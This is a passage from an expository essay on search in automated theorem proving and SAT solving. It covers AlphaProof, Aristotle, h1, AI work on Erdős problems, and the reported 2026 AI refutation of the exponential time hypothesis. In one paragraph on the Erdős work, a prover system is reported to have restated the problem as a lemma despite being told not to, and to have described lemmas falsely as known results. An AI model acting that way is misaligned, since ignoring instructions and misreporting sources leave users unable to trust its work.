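  | inl hq =>           -- case 1: q holds
    left                -- goal: p ∧ q
    exact ⟨hp, hq⟩      -- case 1 finished
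  | inr hr =>           -- case 2: r holds
    right               -- goal: p ∧ r
    exact ⟨hp, hr⟩      -- no goals left
```

The prover needs only one tactic that works for each goal, which is an OR choice. If a tactic such as `cases h` creates several goals, the prover must prove all of them, which is an AND condition. A game tree has the same structure. The prover's tactics correspond to one player's moves, and the resulting goals correspond to the opponent's replies.

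Lean would also accept `left` as the first tactic. That would leave the goal "p and q", which doesn't follow, since r might be the one that holds. Lean would not flag the mistake at that point.

As with lemmas, when a tactic splits a goal into independent parts, the amounts of search needed for the parts add instead of multiplying. Parts that share an unknown aren't independent. Suppose the goal is to find a number x with x > 3 and x < 5, and the prover postpones choosing x. If it then proves the first part by choosing x = 9, it can't prove the second. Recent provers therefore keep such parts together.

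### GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), by Stanislas Polu and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, dealt with the unlimited choice of steps by having a language model write the next step as text. Their program, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, a simpler formal language than Lean. Its search multiplied the probabilities of the steps leading to each open goal and expanded the goal with the highest product. Ordering goals by probability alone can make the search follow a likely but useless path for too long. Polu and Sutskever improved the search by training a value function on the results of earlier searches, then searching again. GPT-f proved about 56% of a held-out set of theorems.

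At Meta, Lample, Lacroix and colleagues adapted AlphaZero's search to AND–OR trees in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (2022). In each round, their program picks a tactic for a goal by a rule like AlphaGo's, does the same for every subgoal the tactic creates, and continues until it reaches unexplored goals, then expands them all. A tactic's value is the product of its subgoals' estimated chances of having a proof, so two subgoals at 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.45.

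This search proved 65.4% of held-out Metamath theorems with a model trained on human proofs. Repeatedly training the model on its own searches raised the figure to 82.6%, but those searches included attempts at the held-out theorems. The training data never included human proofs of those theorems.

### AlphaProof: training on 80 million statements

AlphaProof's network has three billion parameters. It reads the current goals, proposes tactics and estimates how many more tactics the proof needs. Each tactic counts as −1, so a goal that needs seven more has a value of −7. If a tactic leaves two goals that need three and seven more, their joint value is also −7. AlphaProof counts only the longest branch, so splitting off a goal with a shorter proof doesn't lower the value.

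AlphaProof samples a few tactics from the network for each goal, and samples more if the search keeps returning to that goal. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes an open framework modelled on AlphaProof, and the framework's settings give an idea of how narrow the search can be. Its model produces six tactics at a time. The search samples another batch at a goal when the number of batches so far is at most 0.05 × N^0.6, where N is the number of visits to that goal. The opening goal gets its second batch after about 150 visits and its twelfth after about 8,000, so a search of 8,192 simulations tries at most 72 first steps out of an unlimited number.

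AlphaProof's network first learned to predict the next piece of text in about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human Lean proofs. Finally, it learned from its own searches, as AlphaZero did. But theorem proving has no starting position from which self-play can generate everything else, so AlphaProof needed a large supply of statements. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were presumably wrong, but that does little harm because AlphaProof can still try to prove or disprove a mistranslated statement.

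The last stage took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), equivalent to running 4,000 chips for 20 days. The finished network solved about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions never reached that rate, even with far more search.

More search on each problem still helped. Increasing compute per problem from two TPU-minutes to twelve TPU-hours, a 360-fold increase, raised the success rate by over ten percentage points on both IMO problems and problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates.

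For problems that AlphaProof still could not solve, DeepMind trained the network specifically on each problem. A language model generated up to millions of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations. AlphaProof then repeated its main training loop on these variants while continuing to attempt the original, learning from the easier variants it could solve.

This test-time training raised success rates by another 15 points over the twelve-hour search, but it used far more computation. The fastest gains came within the first 50 TPU-days per problem, which is 100 times the computation of the longest ordinary search, and the runs continued for hundreds of TPU-days. Ordinary search had gained about four points for every tenfold increase in computation. If that rate had continued, it would have gained about eight more points at 50 TPU-days and about twelve at 500. So training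 on variants probably beats searching for longer, but by less than 15 points.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, after days of computation. Its main training run used 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to 160,000 searches of twelve TPU-hours each but only 1,600 test-time runs of 50 TPU-days each. For the hardest problems, a large part of the computation has to be done separately for each problem.

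### Aristotle: informal lemmas and disproofs

*Aristotle* (2025) describes Harmonic's prover, which solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. The prover runs a similar tree search with a model of over 200 billion parameters, and treats identical states as one so that it doesn't search them twice.

When a tactic creates several goals, Aristotle works on the hardest first, since all of them must be proved. If one goal has a 90% chance of a proof and another 10%, effort spent on the easy one first is wasted nine times in ten. Aristotle can also spend part of its search trying to prove the negation of any goal. In the short proof above, a premature `left` leaves a goal that fails when p and r are true and q is false. Disproving that goal would let the search drop the branch instead of continuing to try to prove it. This supplies some of the missing feedback on wrong steps, although some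 goals can be too hard either to prove or to disprove.

The search gets its lemmas from a separate procedure in ordinary language:

1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganises the proof as a series of lemmas with very short proofs.
3. It translates the lemmas' statements into Lean and corrects them from Lean's error messages.
4. The tree search tries to prove each lemma, then the theorem, using the lemmas it has already proved.
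5. If the theorem remains unproved, the model keeps the proved lemmas, revises the list and starts again.

The informal proof can be useful even when it is wrong. In its draft proof for Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO, Aristotle confused sequences that always decrease with sequences that decrease at some point, but it repaired the error while translating the argument into Lean. Harmonic also retrained the model on its own searches between attempts at a problem. The retrained model solved problems that the original had failed to solve with the same amount of search.

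Good lemmas for a contest problem don't guarantee success on a longer argument. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that Aristotle failed, after tens of hours, to formalise two research papers, while its own system finished both with 258 lemmas and theorems. (The comparison comes from the developers of the rival system.)

### Writing the whole proof at once

A language model can also write an entire Lean proof in one go. A single wrong step ruins the attempt unless the model is given Lean's error messages and asked to repair the proof. ByteDance's Seed-Prover, which repaired its proofs this way, also reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO. Harmonic notes that the lead on other benchmarks had gone back and forth between the two approaches for two years. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam,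 and that the agents AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12.

Wang, Ren and colleagues collected results for smaller provers, including their own model, Reaper-1. Each prover had 32 attempts at each of the 244 problems in the miniF2F test set, most of which come from school contests.

| Prover | Parameters | Method | miniF2F | PutnamBench (of 660) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagoras-Prover | 4 billion | Whole proofs | 86.1% | Not reported |
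| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 billion | Whole proofs | 84.6% | 25 |
| Reaper-1 | 1.7 billion | Tree search | 79.9% | 21 |
| Kimina-Prover-RL | 1.7 billion | Whole proofs | 76.6% | Not reported |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | Whole proofs | 75.6% | 9 |
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | 7 billion | Tree search | 63.8% | Not reported |

Neither method is clearly better, and the same number of attempts can take different amounts of computation. One attempt by Reaper-1 is a search of up to 8,192 simulations. All its attempts on miniF2F took about three hours on 32 graphics cards, an average of 44 card-seconds per search.

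By 2026 the strongest results came from general language models that repeatedly revised proofs using feedback from Lean. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of this method, also called h1. The model edits a Lean file, receives the errors and remaining goals after every edit, and can look up facts in the library. It periodically summarises its findings and continues from the summary. The program keeps only the current file, not a search tree. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 problems then in PutnamBench, compared with the 21 and 25 in the table. The models used with h1 are far larger than those in the table, and their training data may have included solutions, as Moalla and colleagues concede. But h1 also solved all 12 Putnam problems from 2025 and all six IMO problems from 2026, using models that, according to the paper, predate either the problems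 or their solutions.

Early feedback seems to matter as much here as search theory predicts. AxProverBase, another simple loop, rewrites the whole proof after each round of errors. With Gemini 3 Flash and at most $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 Putnam problems, while h1 solved 69 with the same model and limit. Without its tools for looking things up and testing fragments, h1 still solved 49.

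Counting attempts is no longer a useful way to compare systems, because a single attempt can be very long. Successful attempts by h1 went through up to 1,123 rounds of summarising, ran for up to 95 hours, and produced up to 7,124 lines of proof. Moalla and colleagues therefore compare systems by cost.

### What training took out of the tree

Reap records its searches, so Wang, Ren and colleagues could measure how training changed them. They first trained Reaper-1 to imitate existing proofs, then had it learn from its own searches in five stages. The table covers the 151 problems that all three versions solved.

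| | After imitation | After stage 4 | After stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics in the proof (mean) | 21.7 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| States in the search tree (mean) | 2,368 | 162 | 119 |
| Characters per tactic (median) | 19 | 23 | 66 |
| Time to run a tactic (median, ms) | 12.0 | 15.2 | 43.2 |

(The paper prints the first tree size as 2.368, which must be a slip, since the proofs alone averaged over 21 steps.)

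The tree shrank twentyfold even though the effective branching factor, calculated with the number of tactics as the depth, rose from about 1.4 to 1.6 and then to 2.5. These figures are rough because they come from averages, but they suggest that the tree shrank because the proofs needed fewer steps, which outweighed the extra branching.

Stage 5, the last stage, used fewer steps mainly because each step did more. Multiplying the size of the tree by the text and running time per tactic suggests that stage 5 roughly doubled both the text in the tree and the time Lean spent running it. Many long tactics also call Lean's automatic solvers, which run their own searches that don't appear in the tree. Reaper-1's training measured effort by counting each tactic as one unit, so combining several operations into one tactic made a proof appear to take less effort. Across all 244 problems, stage 5 raised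 the success rate only from 78.3% to 79.9%.

Training as a whole added far more solved problems than search could add afterwards. With 32 attempts, Reaper-1 solved 152 problems after imitation and 195 by the end of training. Cutting the final model's search from 8,192 simulations to 512 reduced the number solved by only seven, and removing its value function reduced it by two. The five training stages took 60 days on one graphics card, about 15 times the computation of the miniF2F test.

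### Whether written reasoning removes search

Most of the new models reason at length in text before they write any Lean. That text can contain a search even though it is a single sequence, because a model can try an idea, abandon it when it fails, and go back to an earlier point, as a tree search does. Writing also removes the limit on sequential steps that a chess network faces, because each new word takes another pass through the network and can depend on all the words before it.

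Longer reasoning lowered the total cost of h1's proof search. With Gemini 3.1 Pro set to reason briefly, h1 solved 89 of 100 Putnam problems at $20.63 each. With Gemini set to reason at length, h1 solved 99 at $5.34 each and needed far fewer checks by Lean. If reasoning had only moved the search from Lean into text, the total cost should have stayed about the same.

That result has two possible explanations. The model may consider fewer possibilities because it reasons more about each, or it may consider just as many with less computation, since a sentence takes less work to write than a formal argument. Probably both happen. One sentence explaining why induction can't work rules out every Lean proof that begins with induction, which is a whole branch of the search tree, but a model that drafts and discards twenty ideas is still searching. Nobody has a good way to count the branches in such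 a text, and models don't always show their reasoning, so cost remains the best available measure of search.

With Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 50 of the 100 problems when it summarised its work after every step, 72 with ten steps between summaries, and 60 with 200. Moalla and colleagues think that models work less well as their context fills up, which may explain the drop from 72 to 60.

### Nine Erdős problems and 44 conjectures about sequences

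Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran a DeepMind system on all 353 open Erdős problems that had been stated in Lean at the time. It resolved nine, including two questions that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which a language model had translated into Lean.

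In the full system, many copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro improve partial proofs, which are Lean files with gaps. A cheaper model compares the partial proofs and gives them Elo ratings. The system then uses a selection rule from the AlphaGo family to choose which to develop next, so it searches over drafts of proofs instead of moves. Each copy can also send a gap to AlphaProof.

Problem 125 shows how the parts work together. It concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 to a number that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether, for all large N, these sums make up more than some fixed positive fraction of the numbers up to N, and the answer is no. In an early draft of the proof, AlphaProof spent ten minutes on four unproved steps and filled in three. The fourth held the main difficulty. Gemini then split that step in two, first showing that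 some power of 3 lies close to a power of 4, and then that the sums leave large gaps at that scale. After a few more edits, AlphaProof filled in everything in under three minutes.

The failures often came from bad lemmas. Dividing a proof into lemmas saves search only if the lemmas are easier than the theorem, but the system would put the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the problem in slightly different words. It kept doing this even when told not to. It also relied on lemmas that it wrongly described as known results.

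Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. The cost per solved problem is much higher, because most of the 353 searches failed. At $300 each, the searches would have cost about $106,000 in total, or nearly $12,000 for every problem solved.

They then tried simpler systems on the nine solved problems. The simplest was a loop much like h1, in which Gemini writes proofs, Lean checks them, and no information carries over between attempts. Given 100 attempts per problem, it solved all nine. The full system cost a half to a fifth as much as the loop on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as much on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof's tree search alone nor the loop with smaller models solved any of the nine.

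This comparison used only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show whether the simple loop would have solved others. That selection favours the full system, which makes the loop's nine out of nine more impressive. Tsoukalas and colleagues chose the complicated design because simple loops did poorly on contest problems when they planned the work. They attribute simple loops' improvement since then partly to better models.

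Moalla and colleagues later ran h1 on six of these problems with the same Gemini model. On five of them, a single long attempt succeeded 82.5% of the time, at an average of $121 per success. Three attempts of DeepMind's simple loop succeeded 75.4% of the time at $191, and the full system 76% at $317. The full system kept an advantage only on problem 125, where all 16 of h1's attempts failed when Lean ran out of time.

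### Epoch AI's harder selection

The problems in Bloom's catalogue vary widely in difficulty. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" in the catalogue roughly means that at least one mathematician had looked for a published solution and not found one. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems that the catalogue hadn't marked as solved. Other problems had attracted little attention.

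*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a stricter test of 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none. In h1, GPT-5.6 Sol had settled eight of 236 open targets from a broader collection.

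Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and it solved three more:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The individual successes were cheap, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. On the five solved problems, 14 of 20 attempts succeeded, while all 172 attempts on the others failed. Sorting problems by whether any attempt worked makes some contrast inevitable, but if most of the problems had been only slightly too hard, one would expect more of them to have been solved once or twice. Either the unsolved problems need much more search than these budgets allowed, or the model gives some necessary idea almost no probability, in which case more attempts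 of the same kind won't help much.

### What an unsolved problem can show

When someone finds a proof, the work they did sets an upper limit on the search the problem requires. A failed search doesn't show that the problem requires more, because a better idea might lead to a proof quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's own page, reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. At least a dozen of the 17 were still unsolved in the September results, so anyone who took those results as a sign of irreducible search would have been wrong about these problems within two months.

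A proof attempt in Lean may also fail for reasons that have little to do with finding the idea. An OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version takes 1.2 million lines, mainly because it includes a proof of a deep known result that Lean's library lacked. No guidance could have produced those lines within a $300 budget. Adding the result to the library would remove most of them, so the length of a Lean proof depends on what others have already formalized.

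Formal statements can also be wrong. DeepMind's system resolved problem 125 in an unintended sense of "density" before its developers corrected the statement, and h1 disproved a version of the Poincaré conjecture that was missing a hypothesis. A statement may also have neither a proof nor a disproof from Lean's axioms, in which case no search would ever finish.

Unsolved problems are more useful for comparing kinds of guidance. If two models have the same budget, tools and problems, the difference in what they leave unsolved reflects how well they search. Repeating the test each year, without the problems whose solutions may have entered the training data, would show how quickly guidance is improving, but not how far it can improve.

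One limit on proof search has been proved. Suppose a computable formula could turn the length of any provable statement into a maximum length for its shortest proof. A program could then decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that length. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this in general, so no such formula exists. Some short theorems must therefore have no proof short enough for anyone to write down, however the search is guided. The argument doesn't identify these theorems, and nobody has shown that any of Bloom's 68 conjectures is among them.

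## Boolean satisfiability: modest practical gains and a refuted hardness conjecture

A search for a proof in Lean may never end, but a search for values that satisfy a Boolean formula always does, because each of its variables can only be true or false. In 3-SAT, the formula is a list of clauses with at most three alternatives each. The question is whether some assignment of values makes at least one alternative true in every clause. For example, the formula

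(¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) ∧ (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d) ∧ (b ∨ e ∨ f)

has six variables and therefore 64 possible assignments. (The sign ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and".) Making b false and e true satisfies it, whatever the other values are.

The search tree for a Boolean formula with n variables has a branching factor of 2 and a depth of n. 3-SAT is NP-hard, like the travelling salesman problem. Engineers translate many practical problems, such as checking whether a chip design can produce a wrong output, into Boolean formulas.

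### How a solver prunes the tree

Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. On the formula above, a solver might go through these steps:

1. It guesses that a is true, which forces nothing else. It then guesses that e is true, which satisfies the last clause.
2. It guesses that b is true. The first clause now forces c to be true, and the second forces d to be true. This leaves the third clause with no true alternative, which is a conflict.
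3. It works out the cause. The second and third clauses together rule out b and c both being true, and the first makes c true whenever a and b are. So a and b can't both be true, and the solver adds the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b) to the formula.
4. It returns to the point where it had guessed only a. The new clause forces b to be false, and after guessing e again the solver has a solution.

Filling in forced values is called propagation. The guess about e did not contribute to the conflict, so a solver that backed up and tried e as false could have run into the same conflict. The learned clause prevents this by excluding a quarter of all assignments, wherever they lie in the search tree.

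Propagation alone provably lowers the exponent. The PPZ algorithm, named after Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák and Francis Zane, goes through the variables in random order. It fills in a value if a clause forces one and otherwise flips a coin. According to the *CSE599 Spring 2024 Notes* (2024), it needs about 2^(n − n/k) attempts, times a factor of n², for n variables and clauses with k alternatives. For 3-SAT that is 2^(2n/3), as if propagation supplied a third of the values. The effective branching factor falls from 2 to 1.59, and 100 variables take about 10^20 attempts instead of 10^30, ignoring the n². Later refinements have lowered the branching factor to about 1.31.

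### Why the number of variables is a poor guide

Solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables. These formulas describe circuits, programs or timetables, so a few variables determine most of the others, and most clauses connect variables from the same part of the design. When choosing which variable to guess next, solvers usually prefer those from recent conflicts. This keeps them working on one part until they have learned the clauses needed there. Researchers still can't fully explain why this works so well.

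A random formula has no such parts. Random 3-SAT formulas with about 4.26 clauses per variable are near the point where they change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable. A solver that can handle millions of variables in other kinds of formulas can fail on these with only several hundred.

Some small formulas with a very regular structure are just as hard. A formula stating that 21 pigeons each sit in one of 20 holes, with no two sharing a hole, needs only 420 variables and 4,221 clauses. A person can easily see that it has no solution because there are more pigeons than holes, but a solver limited to the steps above has no way to count them.

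The solver derives each learned clause by resolution, which means combining earlier clauses as in step 3. When it reports that a formula has no solution, its learned clauses therefore amount to a resolution proof. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole formulas has exponential length, and Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved the same in 1988 for almost all random formulas with enough clauses per variable. Such a solver therefore needs exponential time to show that these formulas have no solution, however well it picks its variables.

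This is a rare case of a proved minimum for the search, but it holds for only one way of reasoning. A solver that can count the pigeons and the holes finishes almost at once, for the same reason that counting colours settles the domino puzzle.

### What learned guidance has added

In 2018, Daniel Selsam and colleagues introduced NeuroSAT, a neural network trained on random formulas with up to 40 variables. They trained it only to predict whether each formula had a solution, yet they could often read a solution from its internal values. It also solved larger formulas than it had trained on when they let it run longer. They did not claim it could compete with ordinary solvers.

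In 2019, Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner used the idea to guide solvers with a system called NeuroCore. Its network predicts which variables belong to an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that cannot all be satisfied together. The solver keeps its usual search but periodically replaces its own variable scores with these predictions. On problems from the 2018 SAT Competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds each, NeuroCore helped the solver MiniSat solve 10% more problems and Glucose 11% more. When the network was trained specifically on scheduling problems, Glucose solved 20% more of them within an hour.

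SATLUTION, an NVIDIA system from 2025, used language models to rewrite whole solvers, tens of thousands of lines of code. It started from entries to the 2024 competition and tested each change for correctness and speed. The resulting solvers beat the human-designed winners of the 2025 competition on that year's problems. Because they are ordinary programs, they spend no time running a neural network during the search.

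None of these results shows a change in the growth rate. As with the automatic provers, results at a single time limit can't distinguish a smaller exponent from a constant speed-up. On pigeonhole formulas, Haken's theorem implies that NeuroCore still needs exponential time, because the solver must write an exponentially long proof however well it chooses variables. The theorem doesn't restrict SATLUTION in the same way, because a language model that rewrites a solver could add a different kind of reasoning, such as counting. Showing that SATLUTION had changed the growth rate would require timing the old and new solvers on increasingly large formulas from the same family.

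### A formal claim of irreducible search

Haken's theorem covers one kind of reasoning. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about every kind. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it as the claim that, for some constant c > 0, no deterministic algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(cn) times a polynomial in the length of the formula. For search trees, this would mean that no method could push the effective branching factor below some fixed number greater than 1 on every formula.

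ETH was perhaps the clearest formal claim that some search is irreducible, but it was weaker than it may sound. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes it as holding that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer, yet ETH allowed the constant c in the exponent to be tiny. If c were 0.00001, ETH would be true and a formula with a million variables might take only 2^10 steps, times the polynomial factor. Like the worst-case theorems about games, ETH also concerned only how running time grows with formula size, not the time needed for formulas of any particular size.

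Theorists relied on ETH to show that other algorithms were close to the best possible. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding k people who all know one another in a group of n. Trying every set of k takes about n^k steps, and ETH implied that no algorithm could do fundamentally better.

### The refutations of October 2026

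On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof by one of its models that ETH is false. Anthropic published one by its own model a few hours later. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, both models had reached the result on 16 October.

The two algorithms solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in time

2^O(n log log n/√log n),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The O hides a constant factor in the exponent. Since log log n grows more slowly than √log n, the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c > 0. The same bound holds for clauses of any fixed length k, so it also refutes the strong exponential time hypothesis, which claimed that the exponent gets as close to n as one likes when k is large.

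Both companies say they checked their proofs in Lean. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker bound than its paper. A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from what the accompanying paper proves. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, though Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. The risk of a mismatch is smaller for ETH, because the claim is short and readers can compare its Lean version with the definition of 3-SAT.

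OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT to verify and study its proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi had proposed the hypothesis. Williams had publicly doubted it for years and told AFP that he felt vindicated. As of late November, the three don't appear to have published a verdict. GeekWeek reports criticism of OpenAI for choosing its own reviewers.

Evidence for the refutation now goes beyond that review. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a proof within days, aiming for simplicity rather than the best bound. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed in November with an 18-page proof that they call elementary and self-contained. They used ChatGPT extensively but credit the main ideas to themselves. Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote about it, but thought it "safe to assume now that the exponential-time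 hypothesis is toast". That seems right, since an error would have to survive the Lean checks and recur in several proofs that people wrote to be readable.

### Counting solutions without visiting them

The new algorithms count solutions by algebra rather than pruning the search tree with better guesses. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with the three-variable formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (y ∨ z), which has five solutions.

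If the two clauses shared no variable, one could count the solutions of each separately and multiply. With 100 variables in two unconnected halves, that means trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Here y connects the clauses, so the method loosens the connection gradually:

1. It replaces y in the second clause with the blend (1 − T)·y + T·z, where T is a number it can vary. At T = 0 the formula is unchanged.
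2. It writes each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 if an assignment satisfies the clause and 0 if not. For the first clause this is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). Multiplying the clauses and adding up over all eight assignments gives 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 1 the second clause has become (z ∨ z), which no longer involves y. The formula splits, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3.
4. The total is a straight line in T with slope −2. Going back from T = 1 to T = 0 therefore adds 2, which gives the correct count of 5.

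The algorithm counts at values of T where the formula splits, then reconstructs the answer for the original, connected formula from those counts.

In a larger formula, the total is a curve of high degree instead of a line. Determining a curve of degree d takes d + 1 points, or fewer if the algorithm also has the slope and higher derivatives at each point. Also, no value of T removes all the connections in a tangled formula. The variables therefore fall into groups, and a clause may depend on another group only through a few summaries, such as how many of that group's variables are true. For each combination of summary values, the groups are independent, so the algorithm counts each group separately and multiplies the results.

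This creates three sources of work. The time to count inside a group doubles with each added variable, smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer points requires more information about the slope at each. OpenAI's construction keeps the work from each source below 2^(cn), for any c, once n is large enough. Dias and Lima give the number of groups as roughly √(log n)/(log log n)². Ignoring constants, that formula gives less than one group at a million variables, so the method would not be able to split them.

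*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes the different approach that Anthropic's algorithm takes. The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every node shares some bits with every other node. It rewrites the tests that keep these shared bits equal, expressing them as sums and differences of simpler terms, then merges nodes and repeats. Each level of this recursion squares the number of nodes and divides the exponent by about √2. Halving the exponent therefore takes two levels, which raise the number of nodes to the fourth power. This produces the √log n in the bound and explains why the gain grows so slowly.

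### What the bound is worth at real sizes

The table gives the exponent as a fraction of n, assuming the hidden constant is 1. Trying every assignment corresponds to a fraction of 1.

| Number of variables | With base-2 logarithms | With natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| 10^12 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| 10^80 | 0.49 | 0.38 |

At a million variables and with base-2 logarithms, the exponent is still about 0.97n. OpenAI's paper uses natural logarithms, which would make it 0.71n, but the choice of base only changes the hidden constant. The best older algorithms for 3-SAT have an exponent of about 0.39n at every size. Even with natural logarithms, the new bound doesn't beat them until n is around 10^79, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

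The real constants are much larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate that with a constant of 2, the bound beats trying every assignment only beyond about 10^32 variables, and with a constant of 10, only beyond 10^3517. They also traced the constant in OpenAI's sharper bound, 2^O(n/√log n), which holds when the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, n. For random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable, that constant is about 600,000. The proof then guarantees a gain only when n has more than 500 billion binary digits, so nobody could write down a formula large enough to benefit.

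Majdoddin tried to bring down the constant in Anthropic's algorithm. He directed the work and says that Claude models developed the proofs and drafted the text. For general 3-SAT, he estimates that the original algorithm beats the best older ones only beyond 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, and that his improvements lower this threshold to 2^(8.6 × 10^9). He also argues that no algorithm built from the same kind of merges can beat the older ones below about 2^6000 variables, whatever its constants, so if he is right, a usable version needs a new idea.

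The new methods also do not use the structure that makes industrial formulas easy. For example, if a formula is a chain in which each clause connects only one variable to the next, a simple program can count its solutions in time proportional to its length. Dias and Lima prove that one version of OpenAI's method takes time exponential in about the cube root of the length on the same chain, at least in their model of its running time.

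### What replaces the hypothesis

An older and weaker conjecture than ETH has not been refuted. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured that satisfiability can't be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that this is equivalent to the claim that 3-SAT can't be solved in time 2^(n^(1−ε)). The new algorithms are much slower than that, because √log n grows more slowly than any power of n.

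Most results that assumed ETH then need only a small change. Suppose a quick translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a problem of size s². ETH implied that this problem needs time exponential in the square root of its size, while the older conjecture implies that it needs time exponential in any power of its size below one half. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports Daniel Lokshtanov's worry that around 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues are more optimistic, but they concede that their method does not preserve any result that depended on logarithmic factors in the exponent.

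The surviving conjecture is also a weaker claim about how much search is unavoidable in practice. An algorithm that ran in time 2^(n^0.99) would refute it, but at a million variables that running time would still be 2^(0.87n). The conjecture is no better supported by proof than ETH was, since nobody has ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT.

### Which other problems gain

A faster algorithm for 3-SAT speeds up another problem only if translating that problem into 3-SAT adds few variables. Fortnow points out that Subset Sum and Travelling Salesman do not benefit. The best algorithms for them still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, respectively.

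Travelling Salesman shows why. A tour of n cities is a list of n names, each taking about log n bits, so a formula for the problem needs at least about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent of roughly n × √(log n) × log log n, which is more than n, because writing the problem as a formula adds a factor of log n and the bound divides by only about √(log n). *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) reports the same obstacle for problems whose solution has to be a connected part of a network, since the natural way to express connectedness in a formula also takes about n log n variables.

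Problems with compact translations into satisfiability do gain. They include Vertex Cover, which asks for a small set of points that touches every line in a network, and Cluster Editing, which asks whether adding or removing at most k lines can turn a network into separate groups in which every two points are joined by a line. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) shows that Cluster Editing can be solved in c^k steps, times a polynomial, for every c > 1, which ETH had implied was impossible. This required a different translation, because the standard one doesn't give a formula of size proportional to k.

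### What it implies for proof search

Theorists describe a search for a proof as a nondeterministic computation. The machine first guesses the proof and then checks it. If guessing and checking take T steps, an ordinary machine can try every guess in about 2^T steps. Fortnow reports an observation by Bernardo Subercaseaux that the new methods reduce this to

2^O(T (log log T)³/√log T)

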